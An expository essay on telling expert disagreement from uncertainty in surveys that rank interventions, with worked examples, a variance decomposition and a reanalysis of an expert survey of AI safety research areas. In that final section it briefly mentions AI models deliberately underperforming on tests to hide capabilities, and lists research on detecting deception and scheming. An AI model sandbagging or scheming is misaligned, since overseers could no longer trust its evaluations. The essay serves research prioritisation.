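# Disagreement and uncertainty in expert surveys that rank interventions

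## What disagreement and uncertainty mean in a survey of experts

In an expert survey that ranks interventions, specialists judge a list of options and an organiser uses their answers to rank the options by priority. An intervention is anything somebody could fund or adopt, so the list may mix actions, policies and lines of research. Such surveys are most useful when nobody has measured the options directly, or when the decision must be made before anyone could measure them. In the simplest design, each expert gives each option a single score, and the organiser ranks the options by their mean scores.

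Suppose a foundation asks 20 experts to rate its proposals from 1 (almost no benefit for the money) to 5 (a very large benefit), and four proposals each get a mean rating of exactly 3.

All 20 experts give proposal A a 3, and all of them are sure, perhaps because it extends a programme that other regions have run for decades with modest results that nobody disputes. Proposal B also gets twenty 3s, but no one has tried anything like it. It could turn out worthless or excellent, and the experts choose 3 because they have no reason to go higher or lower. Proposal C gets ten 1s and ten 5s, and every expert is sure. Proposal D gets the same scores as C, but the experts only lean towards the scores they give.

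| Proposal | Ratings from the 20 experts | State of mind of each expert | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | twenty 3s | sure | 3 |
| B | twenty 3s | unsure | 3 |
| C | ten 1s, ten 5s | sure | 3 |
| D | ten 1s, ten 5s | unsure | 3 |

The four proposals tie on the foundation's list because it ranks by mean score alone. A proposal with a mean of 3.1 goes above all of them and one with 2.9 goes below. The foundation could improve the list a little by printing how many experts chose each score, which would distinguish A and B from C and D. But A would still look like B, and C like D, because the experts' forms were identical within each pair. No later analysis of those forms can separate them, because the foundation did not ask the experts how sure they were.

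### Disagreement, uncertainty and divisive proposals

Disagreement here means the spread between the experts' best estimates. Uncertainty means the spread within one expert's own beliefs, that is, how wide a range of outcomes she takes seriously; the uncertainty of a panel is the average of this over its members. Proposal A has neither, B has uncertainty without disagreement, C has disagreement without uncertainty, and D has both. (The two add up to the total spread of the panel's beliefs, and a short formula makes this exact.)

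Economists who study forecasts have distinguished disagreement from uncertainty since at least the 1980s. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987), Zarnowitz and Lambros defined consensus as the degree of agreement among different people's single-number predictions of the same quantity, and uncertainty as the diffuseness of the probability distributions that go with those predictions. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reproduces Zarnowitz and Lambros's illustration of two forecasters whose central forecasts are close together. Both forecasters have narrow distributions in one version and wide ones in the other, but their central forecasts don't change, so uncertainty differs between the versions while disagreement stays the same.

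The spread of a panel's answers is not a reliable measure of how unsure its members are. Thin evidence may well leave experts both doubtful and divided, but on B everyone is very unsure and still gives the same answer, while on C the experts disagree even though they are confident.

A divisive proposal, such as C, is one that some experts place high and others place low, each with some confidence. The experts on D have hunches, and a definition that left out confidence would group them with C's. Voting research mostly uses rankings, which don't record how sure anyone is, so its definitions leave confidence out. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* that an alternative is intuitively divisive when one group favours it and others oppose it, but that no canonical definition exists yet.

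Measures of divisiveness can give different results when opinion is split unevenly. Suppose half of the voters rank an option first out of fifteen and the other half rank it last. In a second case, only one voter in twenty ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. Measured by the variance of the option's rank, a standard measure of spread, the even split is about five times as divisive as the uneven one. Another measure compares the option's average standing among voters who prefer it to some rival with its average standing among those who do not, and on that measure Ouaguenouni and colleagues find the two cases equally divisive. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, thinks it at best unclear that variance is the right tool for measuring divisiveness. The difference matters to a funder. A proposal that nineteen experts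 rate 1 and one expert rates 5 has a mean of 1.2 and sits near the bottom of any list, and a definition of divisiveness cannot settle whether it deserves a second look.

### What a single number can stand for

All of this depends on an expert's "best estimate", a term that can be ambiguous. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, point out that survey organisers generally don't tell forecasters whether their prediction should be the mean, the median or the most likely value of what they believe. Forecasters who share the same beliefs can therefore give different answers, and those who disagree can give the same one.

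Proposal D shows how much this can matter. Suppose each expert in the favourable camp thinks there is a 40% chance that the right score is 5, a 15% chance that it is 4, 10% for 3, 15% for 2 and 20% for 1. The most likely score is then 5, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.4, which an expert who has to choose a whole number will write down as 3. If the unfavourable camp holds the mirror image of these beliefs, its mean is 2.6, which also rounds to 3. So if all 20 experts report the score they think most likely, the foundation sees ten 5s and ten 1s, but if they all report their means, it sees twenty 3s, the same result as for B. The split on C would remain in either case, because someone who puts nearly all her probability on 5 will write 5 whether she reports the most likely score, the median or the mean.

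A 3 is hard to interpret because it is the middle of the scale. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025), in *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category*, observe that some people choose the middle to express a neutral view and others because they cannot or do not want to answer, and that one person may do both in the same questionnaire. *Middle alternatives revisited* uses the term "hidden don't know" for some of these answers and argues that they come most often from people who feel they ought to have an opinion. Presumably nearly everyone on a panel of invited experts feels this way. In the survey behind that argument, interviewers asked those who had chosen the middle whether they had no real opinion or had one right in the middle. A funder could easily add the same question. It would identify the experts who had no opinion about B, but not those who had thought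 hard about it and remained unsure.

### What the foundation would do about each proposal

Proposal A needs no further investigation. It is a middling use of money, and the foundation should fund it if money remains after it funds the higher-ranked proposals. The experts could be sure and still be wrong, but the foundation couldn't tell that from their answers.

Proposal B is the candidate for a pilot study. Suppose the foundation funds only proposals it believes to be a 4 or better. A falls short, and a pilot would not change that. B also falls short for now, but a pilot might show that it is a 5, and if it turns out to be a 1, the foundation has lost only the price of the pilot. Before paying for one, the foundation should find out why the experts are unsure. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), which collected experts' judgments of how hard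 the steps of a computer attack would be, gives three possible reasons: the expert does not know the technology, the description lacks detail, or the expert is hesitant by temperament. A pilot is an expensive way to address any of these. It would be cheaper to recruit people who know the technology, or to rewrite a vague proposal and ask again. A pilot is appropriate when well-informed people are still unsure after reading a clear proposal.

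A broad study of whether C works may be the wrong thing to fund, since both camps believe they know the answer. The foundation would do better to ask each camp for its reasons and find the specific claim they disagree about. For example, one camp may expect local officials to block the project, while the other has worked with those officials and found them willing. A few telephone calls might then settle more than a large trial. The effort is worth making because, if the optimists are right, C is a 5 but is ranked among the 3s.

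Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, propose much the same approach for groups that rate items such as online comments. The organiser gives raters more context when they are individually uncertain and has them deliberate when they disagree with one another. Chen and Zhang warn that the wrong remedy may waste effort, because discussion can fail when the group lacks the relevant information, and extra information may have no effect on people who are already certain.

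For D, the foundation should probably gather evidence before it organizes a debate. The two camps have little to teach each other, and people who say they are only leaning one way ought to shift their views when results arrive. If the camps remain after a study and are more certain, the foundation can treat D as it treats C.

### Where a split can come from

When the foundation asks the two camps on C for their reasons, it may learn that ten experts took "benefit" to mean lives saved within five years, while the other ten were thinking of the whole century. Each camp might accept the other's score once it knew this. The remedy is to define the terms and ask again, although any definition also favors some interventions over others. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set a two-year horizon for progress on each research area they listed, and they acknowledge that this puts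 slower work at a disadvantage.

Experts' answers can also differ because they use the scale differently. One expert may give 5s freely while another reserves them for exceptionally rare proposals, so the same opinion yields a 5 from the first and a 3 from the second. The title of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) refers to this problem. Instructions do not reliably prevent it. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that the organisers of a large machine-learning conference told reviewers to give a 3 or higher only to papers in the top 30% of submissions, but nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher.

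Differences in how experts use the scale can be detected, because a harsh marker is harsh about every proposal. If one expert scores every proposal a point below her colleagues, the foundation can discount the gap or ask her to rank the proposals instead. If she gives C a 1 but gives other proposals 4s and 5s, her 1 reflects her view of C. Marking habits could easily turn A's twenty 3s into scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they are a much less likely explanation for ten 1s and ten 5s.

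When few experts respond, chance also affects the ranking. Suppose the whole field is split evenly on C between 1s and 5s, and the foundation hears from four randomly drawn experts instead of 20. There is a one in eight chance that all four agree, for a mean of 1 or 5, a one in two chance that they split three to one, for a mean of 2 or 4, and only a three in eight chance that they split evenly, for a mean of 3. Proposal A, by contrast, would get a mean of 3 from any four experts. On a small panel, then, chance tends to move divisive proposals towards either end of the list, and a proposal may rank at the top partly because of who happened to reply. Having more respondents would fix this problem, but it would not fix a badly worded question.

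The disagreement that remains after these checks is about the proposal itself. Much of it will concern facts, including facts about large-scale conditions that change slowly. The World Economic Forum's *Why do economic forecasters disagree?* (2014) reports that forecasters differ very little about the central bank's interest rate in the near term but substantially about its level in the long run, apparently because they hold different views of fundamentals such as the economy's potential growth. The camps on C could likewise agree on everything that will happen during the grant but disagree about what follows. A trial that ends with the grant would not resolve that disagreement, so the foundation should check that a proposed study would provide evidence about the years in dispute.

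Experts can also agree on every fact and still give different ratings. Suppose C would help a few very poor people a great deal, but the same money could have helped many more people slightly. Two experts who expect exactly the same outcome may honestly rate C a 1 and a 5. Disputes that look scientific from outside can be partly about values. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) found that climate experts agreed more strongly than educated non-experts that the disagreement within climate science was about what policy to recommend in light of the science, not about the science itself. A pilot won't settle a disagreement about values, and a larger panel will only measure more precisely how many people hold each view. The foundation has to choose its own values. It could stop asking for an overall score, ask the experts only what the intervention would do and for whom, and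 apply its own weights.

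## How the total spread divides into disagreement and uncertainty

The foundation could tell its four proposals apart if it asked each expert to spread probability over the possible outcomes instead of giving one score. It would then have 20 distributions for each proposal, and the usual way to combine them is to average them. If half of the experts give an outcome a 10% chance and the other half give it a 30% chance, its chance in the combined distribution is 20%. Statisticians call this combined distribution the linear pool. Its variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean, is the panel's total spread.

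One can picture the averaged distribution as the result of picking an expert at random and then picking an outcome at random from that expert's distribution. The outcome may be far from the panel's mean because the expert has an unusual best estimate (disagreement) or because the outcome is far from what that expert expected (uncertainty).

### Deriving the formula

Take one expert whose distribution has mean m and variance v, and let M be the average of all the experts' means. For any outcome x drawn from her distribution,

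x − M = (x − m) + (m − M)

and squaring both sides gives

(x − M)² = (x − m)² + (m − M)² + 2(x − m)(m − M).

Now average over all the outcomes she considers possible, weighted by her probabilities. The term (x − m)² averages to v, by the definition of variance. The term (m − M)² does not depend on x, so it stays as it is. The last term vanishes, because x − m averages to zero. Her contribution is therefore v + (m − M)², and averaging over the whole panel gives

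total spread = average of v + average of (m − M)².

The average of v is the panel's uncertainty, and the average of (m − M)² is its disagreement. The derivation works for distributions of any shape, but the "best estimate" has to be the mean. If the foundation used each expert's most likely value instead, the last term would not be zero and the two parts would no longer add up to the total spread. *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) shows that the formula also holds if the foundation gives some experts more weight than others, as long as it uses the same weights in every average.

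Two practical points come from Vansteenberghe's *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, a study of inflation forecasters with data up to 2026. All the experts must assign probabilities to the same set of intervals, because mismatched intervals add spread unrelated to their beliefs. The total spread is the variance of the averaged distribution, which is easy to confuse with the much smaller variance of an average of 20 separate draws. One of Vansteenberghe's equations mistakenly gives the smaller variance, but the calculations use the correct one.

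### Three panels with the same total

Suppose three panels each estimate the percentage by which an intervention would cut some risk. Each panel's estimates have a mean of 10 and a total spread of 36.

| Panel | Experts' means | Standard deviation of each expert | Average uncertainty | Disagreement | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | all at 10 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Split | half at 4, half at 16 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
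| Mixed | half at 5.2, half at 14.8 | 3.6 | 12.96 | 23.04 | 36 |

The doubtful panel resembles proposal B and the split panel resembles C. On the mixed panel, each expert's mean is 4.8 away from 10, so disagreement accounts for 4.8 squared, or 23.04, of the total variance of 36, a little under two thirds. The shares have to be calculated from variances because standard deviations don't add up: 3.6 for uncertainty and 4.8 for disagreement combine to make 6, not 8.4.

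A report that gave only the mean and the total spread would make these panels look identical, although their averaged distributions have different shapes. The split panel's distribution has spikes at 4 and 16 and no probability between them, even at the mean of 10. If every expert who is uncertain has a bell-curve distribution, the probability that the cut will be at least 15 is about 20% for the doubtful panel, 24% for the mixed panel and 50% for the split panel. A funder with a threshold in mind therefore needs the whole averaged distribution.

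### Whether the split changes the value of a pilot

A simple choice suggests that, for some purposes, the foundation doesn't need to know where the spread in the averaged distribution came from.

A safe proposal is worth 5. A risky one is worth either 10 or 0, and a pilot costing 0.5 would reveal which. Let q be the probability that the risky proposal is worth 10. If the foundation runs the pilot first, it gets 10 with probability q, falls back on the safe proposal with probability 1 − q, and pays 0.5 either way:

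10q + 5(1 − q) − 0.5 = 4.5 + 5q.

The pilot plan is worth more than the safe proposal's 5 whenever q exceeds 0.1. If q is above 0.9, the foundation should skip the pilot and fund the risky proposal, because 10q is then more than the pilot plan is worth. At q = 0.5, the pilot plan is worth 7, and each proposal without a pilot is worth 5.

Suppose ten experts are certain that the risky proposal is worth 10, ten are certain that it is worth 0, and the foundation trusts the two camps equally. Then q is 0.5, the pilot plan is worth 7, and the total spread is 25, all of it disagreement. If all 20 experts instead put the chance that the proposal is worth 10 at 50%, the spread is all uncertainty, but the three numbers are the same because the calculation does not depend on whether the spread comes from disagreement or uncertainty.

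The same calculation partly answers what to do about proposals that most experts dismiss. If four experts in 20 are sure of a 10 and the others of a 0, the risky proposal has a mean of 2, far below the safe one, but the pilot plan is worth 5.5. With one enthusiast in 20, the plan is worth 4.75, and the foundation should leave the risky proposal alone unless it can find a pilot that costs less than 0.25. These results assume that the pilot is never wrong. If it were right only 80% of the time, q would have to exceed 0.3 for the pilot to be worth running, so four enthusiasts would no longer be enough.

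People do not always treat the two cases as equal. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reports three studies in which people chose between two equally believable sources that contradicted each other and two that agreed on a vague message carrying equivalent information. They generally preferred the sources that agreed and found the conflicting ones less credible, but their preferences were nearly evenly divided when the outcome at stake was bad. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* made the comparison with American insurers, who saw expert groups that either agreed on a range of probabilities or gave precise figures that differed. The preference has not appeared clearly in every later experiment. Still, a grants committee may well mark down a proposal simply because its advisers disagreed about it, and the pilot calculation does not support doing so.

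### What the foundation should do next

Whether the spread comes from disagreement or shared uncertainty matters once the foundation considers something cheaper than a pilot. Suppose a telephone call between the two camps has a 30% chance of settling their disagreement. If it does, the foundation saves the 0.5 it would have spent on the pilot, so the call is worth making if it costs less than 0.15. When all 20 experts share one doubt, the call is worth almost nothing, because none of them has the missing fact.

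Knüppel and Krüger analyse an example that shows how much forecasters can reduce the total spread by sharing information. An outcome is the sum of two parts and some pure chance. Two forecasters each see only one part, and not the same one, and both give honest distributions. Suppose an engineer knows how well a safety device works and a sociologist knows how many households will use it. Suppose also that the two parts are unrelated, each with a variance of 16, and that chance adds 4. Each expert is missing one part and the chance element, so each correctly states a variance of 20. Their means also differ, adding an average disagreement of 8 and bringing the average total spread to 28. If they tell each other what they know, both can add the two parts together, and only the variance of 4 from chance remains.

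The pilot calculation can go badly wrong when experts disagree about values, a disagreement that neither a pilot nor a call is likely to settle. Suppose that all 20 experts predict the same effects, but half value those effects at 10 and half at 0. An analyst who mistook this for a disagreement about the effects would set q at 0.5 and value the pilot plan at 7. But if the foundation gives the two sets of values equal weight, the risky proposal is worth 5 both before and after the pilot, and the plan is worth only 4.5. The foundation therefore has to establish that the experts disagree about what will happen before it treats a share of them as a probability.

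Even then, averaging may be the wrong way to arrive at q. Suppose two experts start from even odds, examine separate evidence, and each conclude that the chance of a 10 is 80%. The average is 80%, which makes the pilot worthwhile. But each body of evidence favours success by four to one, so together they favour it by sixteen to one. The right figure is about 94%, and the foundation should fund the proposal without a pilot. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows more generally that when forecasters' distributions each have the right width, averaging them produces one that is too wide. If the experts have instead all read the same few studies, they have no separate evidence to combine, and the average of 80% is about right.

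### Overconfidence moves spread into disagreement

The formula divides up the experts' stated beliefs, so it is only as good as their estimates of their own uncertainty. Suppose the members of a large panel all start with a mean of 10 and a variance of 36, and each then carries out a small private study whose error also has a variance of 36. If every expert weighs her study correctly, she moves halfway from 10 towards its result and reports a variance of 18. Because the studies give different results, the panel ends up with a disagreement of 9. If every expert instead thinks her study is three times as precise as it is, she moves three quarters of the way and reports a variance of 9, while disagreement rises to 20.25.

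The total spread is similar for the two panels, at 27 for the careful one and 29.25 for the overconfident one. Disagreement makes up a third of the total for the careful panel but more than two thirds for the overconfident panel, although both had the same evidence. An organiser who saw the overconfident panel's answers might arrange a debate between people who mainly needed more data.

The foundation can sometimes detect this before it knows the outcome by using another identity that Knüppel and Krüger discuss. For any true value, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their average estimate plus their disagreement. For example, if the true cut in risk is 13, the camps on the split panel miss by 9 and 3, so their squared errors are 81 and 9, which average 45. The panel's mean of 10 misses by 3, and its squared error of 9 plus the disagreement of 36 also equals 45.

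The experts' average squared error equals their disagreement plus the squared error of their mean estimate, so it cannot be smaller than their disagreement. Experts who judge their own accuracy correctly state variances that match their squared errors over many questions, so a panel of such experts cannot, on average, have more disagreement than uncertainty. The split panel claims no uncertainty, but its average squared error will be at least 36 whatever the outcome. The mixed panel claims a variance of about 13, but its average squared error will be at least 23. Disagreement might exceed uncertainty on one question through bad luck, but a panel that shows this pattern across many proposals is overconfident, provided that its members understood the questions in the same way.

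When confident camps disagree about a fact behind a divisive proposal, at least one of them is wrong and should have been less sure, but the foundation can't learn which one from this test. A low share of disagreement also doesn't prove that experts judge their own uncertainty well. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which Vansteenberghe analyses, uncertainty makes up 73% of the total spread. That passes the test, but in other tests economic forecasters' stated ranges have been too narrow. Some of the measured disagreement may also come from people who would answer differently if asked again, which researchers can check only by repeating a question.

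By the same identity, the squared error of the average estimate is smaller than the experts' average squared error, and the difference equals their disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to entire distributions. Under a broad family of rules for grading a forecast once the outcome is known, the averaged distribution scores better than the average expert by an amount equal to the disagreement, measured in a way that suits the rule. So among panels whose members are equally accurate, the panel with the most disagreement has the most accurate average.

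The total spread can nevertheless exaggerate how wrong that average is likely to be. In the example of the engineer and the sociologist, the total spread is 28, but the average of their two estimates has a mean squared error of 12. The gap of 16 is twice their disagreement of 8, and Knüppel and Krüger prove that this holds in general when experts state their own variances correctly. They propose moving every expert's distribution to the panel's mean before averaging. This removes the disagreement and leaves a variance of 20, which is still too large but closer to 12. The method performed better than the ordinary average in their simulations and on inflation data. It would be a poor choice for overconfident experts, because their stated variances are too small and disagreement makes up for some of the shortfall. It would also give the split panel a variance of zero.

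### Agreement produced by shared old information

Low disagreement can also mislead. Suppose an intervention's value depends on changing local conditions, and none of the experts has visited the area for years. They may all base their estimates on what is normal for similar places. Their estimates will then be close together because none of them knows how the area now differs from the norm.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) models this effect formally. Its forecasters estimate the current value of something that drifts but tends to return to a long-run average. They all use the same correct model and make exact observations, and differ only in when they last observed the value. Each forecaster starts from the value she last saw and moves her forecast closer to the long-run average the older that observation is.

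Two numbers describe the drift. S² is the variance of the quantity around its long-run average, and ρ is the fraction of any departure from that average that persists, on average, into the next period. A forecaster whose last observation is a periods old has an uncertainty of

S²(1 − ρ^(2a)),

which is zero for a fresh observation and climbs towards S² as the observation ages. Now take two forecasters whose observations are m and m + g periods old. The expected squared difference between their forecasts is

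S²ρ^(2m)(1 − ρ^(2g)).

If g stays the same while m grows, this difference shrinks towards zero, because both forecasters know less and less and their forecasts converge on the long-run average. Shrestha and colleagues call this "stale consensus" and illustrate it with S² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a gap of two periods.

| Age of the newer and older observation | Uncertainty of the two forecasters | Expected squared difference between their forecasts |
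|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 0.36 and 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 6 periods | 0.83 and 0.93 | 0.10 |

For a panel of two, disagreement as defined here is a quarter of the squared difference between the two best estimates. As the observations age, disagreement falls from about 0.09 to 0.02, while average uncertainty rises from 0.55 to 0.88. An organiser who saw only the best estimates would conclude that the panel had become better informed. The full distributions would show the rise in uncertainty, because the forecasters in this model report it honestly.

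The forecasts converge only if the quantity tends to return to a long-run average. Without this tendency, the forecasters stay as far apart on average as they were before, however old their information becomes. The model should therefore apply best where experts share a norm they can fall back on, such as the usual success rate of similar programmes. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on survey data. It could be tested by checking whether, among panels with the same disagreement, those with older information make larger errors.

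An organiser could easily ask each expert for the date of the latest evidence behind her answer. Financial data firms already use such dates. Shrestha and colleagues mention one that gives recent analyst forecasts more weight and excludes stale ones from its combined estimate. Experts may not volunteer the date, because in the model, as everyone's information ages, an expert gains less by proving that hers is fresher.

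Larger economic shocks, like old information, can make people more uncertain and their answers more alike. Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023), in *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, model consumers who each receive a noisy private signal about a shock that affects the whole economy. In their model, noisier signals raise both uncertainty and disagreement, while larger shocks raise uncertainty but reduce disagreement. In American data from the late 1970s to 2020, increases in uncertainty were followed by large and lasting declines in industrial production and employment when disagreement fell, but not when it rose. However, their disagreement index measures only how evenly consumers divide between "better" and "worse", and a large shock can push nearly everyone to the same side while they still differ about its size. The result may therefore not apply to a panel that gives numerical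 estimates.

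## Surveys that take one rating per proposal

If each expert gives a proposal only one rating, the ratings can show how much experts disagree but not how uncertain each expert is. An expert survey on AI reliability and security research shows that funders can still learn a lot from such ratings, but that a ranking can easily hide this information.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to show funders which research would most reduce the risk of severe harm from AI per extra dollar. They divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples of work in each area. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

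Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas in each one, usually three to seven. For each area, they scored their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "importance" statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The "tractability" statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents could also answer "don't know" or skip an area. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, which they calculated by multiplying each area's mean importance by its mean tractability.

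This scale makes a single rating even harder to interpret. "Strongly agree" can mean that the benefit would be very large, or that the expert is very sure it would be large enough to count as significant. Someone who sees a small chance of an enormous benefit has no obvious answer. The ratings therefore probably reflect some of the experts' confidence as well as their views on the size of the benefit, but nobody can separate the two.

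The method draws on a 2023 survey in which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, used expert judgments to identify high-priority policies. Experts in both surveys rated tests for dangerous capabilities among the most promising options. The two panels may well have shared members or an outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups.

### Areas on which the experts split

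O'Brien and colleagues published the variances for the five areas with the strongest consensus and the ten with the most disagreement. The table below lists them all from lowest to highest combined variance and adds each area's place in the ranking. The combined variance is the average of the variances for importance and tractability, and the number of raters is in brackets.

| Research area | Rank | Importance variance | Tractability variance | Combined |
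|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting latent capabilities | 6 | 0.38 (16) | 0.20 (16) | 0.29 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 0.29 (7) | 0.40 (6) | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 0.55 (8) | 0.33 (7) | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 0.44 (14) | 0.46 (15) | 0.45 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 0.50 (9) | 0.44 (9) | 0.47 |
| Specialised chips to compute encrypted data | 61 | 2.29 (7) | 1.33 (7) | 1.81 |
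| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 1.77 (6) | 1.87 (6) | 1.82 |
| Causal incentives | 71 | 1.43 (10) | 2.32 (10) | 1.88 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 2.55 (8) | 1.29 (7) | 1.92 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | 49 | 1.95 (7) | 1.90 (6) | 1.93 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 48 | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 62 | 1.30 (5) | 2.70 (5) | 2.00 |
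| Datacenter security | 34 | 2.14 (7) | 2.29 (7) | 2.21 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 2.95 (7) | 2.17 (6) | 2.56 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 2.63 (12) | 2.97 (12) | 2.80 |

All five consensus areas are in the top 15, while none of the ten divisive ones is in the top 25.

Latent capabilities are harmful abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary tests, sometimes because it underperforms on purpose. Circuit analysis traces which parts of a neural network carry out which computations. Work on robust architectures tries to build AI systems that engineers can verify are safe.

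O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the individual ratings for these areas, but anyone can work most of them out. The ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and very few sets of 12 such numbers have a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Only the following importance ratings fit the published figures:

| Research area | Mean importance | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Latent capabilities | 4.38 | seven 5s, eight 4s, one 3 |
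| Robust architectures | 3.92 | seven 5s, two 4s, one 2, two 1s; or eight 5s, three 2s, one 1 |
| Circuit analysis | 3.43 | two 5s, three 4s, two 1s; or three 5s, one 4, two 2s, one 1 |

Nobody who rated the importance of robust architectures or circuit analysis chose the neutral 3. The mean for architectures was 3.92, close to "agree", but at most two of the 12 raters chose "agree". Most of the 12 strongly agreed that the work would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and three or four disagreed.

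Robust architectures also received a larger share of 5s than latent capabilities did, for both importance and tractability. Seven or eight of 12 raters gave architectures a 5 for importance, compared with seven of 16 for latent capabilities. For tractability, the ratings for architectures must have been five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s, while latent capabilities got four 5s and twelve 4s. Yet architectures ranks 45th and latent capabilities 6th, because a few low ratings pull a mean down a long way. These figures favour latent capabilities for a funder who wants a dependable choice. A funder who can test ideas cheaply and drop the failures has a reason to look at architectures first, unless its supporters are just the people who work on it. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own fields.

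### "Implementation uncertainty"

O'Brien and colleagues found that the highest variances were in areas that try to build safety mechanisms, rather than areas that evaluate risks, and they called this pattern "implementation uncertainty". But they did not ask respondents how sure they were, so the variances measure disagreement, as O'Brien and colleagues say elsewhere in the report.

The label might still be right about the cause. Perhaps the experts' guesses vary because nobody knows whether robust architectures can be built. The experts may just as well have been confident but divided, like the two camps on proposal C. No expert rated importance a 3, which fits confident disagreement slightly better, although someone with only a hunch can also choose a 1 or a 5.

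The option to answer "don't know" makes variance an especially poor guide to uncertainty, because the least certain respondents could leave an area unrated and so have no effect on its variance. If half of the panel answered "don't know" for an area and the other half agreed on a rating, its variance could be low. A follow-up question about confidence would have helped, but it would have made the form longer.

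### Why the top of a ranking looks like consensus

An area can rank at the top by mean rating only if nearly everyone rates it highly, so its ratings must have a small variance. A short derivation gives the exact limit on that variance.

Every rating x on a scale from 1 to 5 satisfies

(5 − x)(x − 1) ≥ 0,

because neither bracket can be negative. Multiplying out gives x² ≤ 6x − 5. If the ratings have mean m, their squares therefore average at most 6m − 5. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², so it cannot exceed

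6m − 5 − m² = (5 − m)(m − 1).

O'Brien and colleagues used the sample variance, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n − 1 instead of the number of raters, n. This raises the limit to

(5 − m)(m − 1)n/(n − 1).

The ratings reach the limit only if they are all 1s and 5s. Without the factor n/(n − 1), the limit is 4 for a mean of 3, 3 for a mean of 4, 1.75 for a mean of 4.5, and zero for a mean of 5. The limit can be lower still when a small group gives whole-number ratings. The third-ranked area, which covers tests for deception and scheming, has a mean importance of 4.75 from four raters. They must have given three 5s and a 4, because no other set of four whole-number ratings has that mean.

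O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders support independent tests for dangerous capabilities within two years, partly because of "strong expert consensus". Much of that consensus follows from the high mean ratings, so a funder who gives extra credit for low variance is partly counting the high mean twice.

However, the ceiling accounts for only part of the difference between areas. The limit on importance variance is about 3.45 for robust architectures and 2.25 for latent capabilities. The actual variances are 2.63 and 0.38, or about 76% and 17% of those limits, and the two percentages would be similar if the ceiling were the only cause. The figure is 66% for circuit analysis and 68% for datacenter security, so raters also disagreed about these areas far more than the means required.

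These percentages are useful for comparing areas with similar means, but they can exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale. Oversight of AI agents, which ranks 4th, reaches 36% of its limit for importance, slightly more than the 32% for causal incentives, which ranks 71st and appears among the divisive areas. But the nine ratings for oversight must have been seven 5s, a 4 and a 3, which is close to agreement. The percentage is high only because the maximum possible variance is so small when the mean is 4.67. Publishing the number of experts who chose each score would be simpler and more informative.

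### Means that depend on three people

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues ranked every area with at least three ratings on both questions and tell readers to treat the results as directional.

Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three ratings for importance. They rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th, with none in the middle. Some of this pattern is to be expected from chance, because means of three ratings vary more than means of ten and so are more likely to end up at either extreme, even if the areas are of similar quality.

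Raters' marking habits may also have contributed. Respondents rated areas by category, and each of the four areas in the category on the theory of deep learning had three raters, probably the same three people. If they were harsh markers, they would have lowered all four scores, which rank 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th. These low ranks are therefore weak evidence for O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that respondents preferred practical evaluation to theory, though the field may well have that preference.

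A small panel can also miss a split, as four experts might on proposal C. If two thirds of a field would give an area a 5 and the rest a 1, three randomly chosen raters would all give it a 5 about 30% of the time. With 12 raters, the chance falls below 1%. The top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as AI models grow, has a mean importance of exactly 5 from three raters. The whole field may agree with them, but three ratings are too few to rule out a substantial minority who disagree.

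Chance can also create an apparent split. If only one expert in ten had a low opinion of robust architectures, a random group of 12 would include three or more of them about 11% of the time. A list of 76 areas is likely to contain a few such splits, and they will tend to appear in a table of the highest variances. Two or three people account for the whole split on circuit analysis. Without their ratings, the area's mean importance would rise from 3.43 to at least 4.4.

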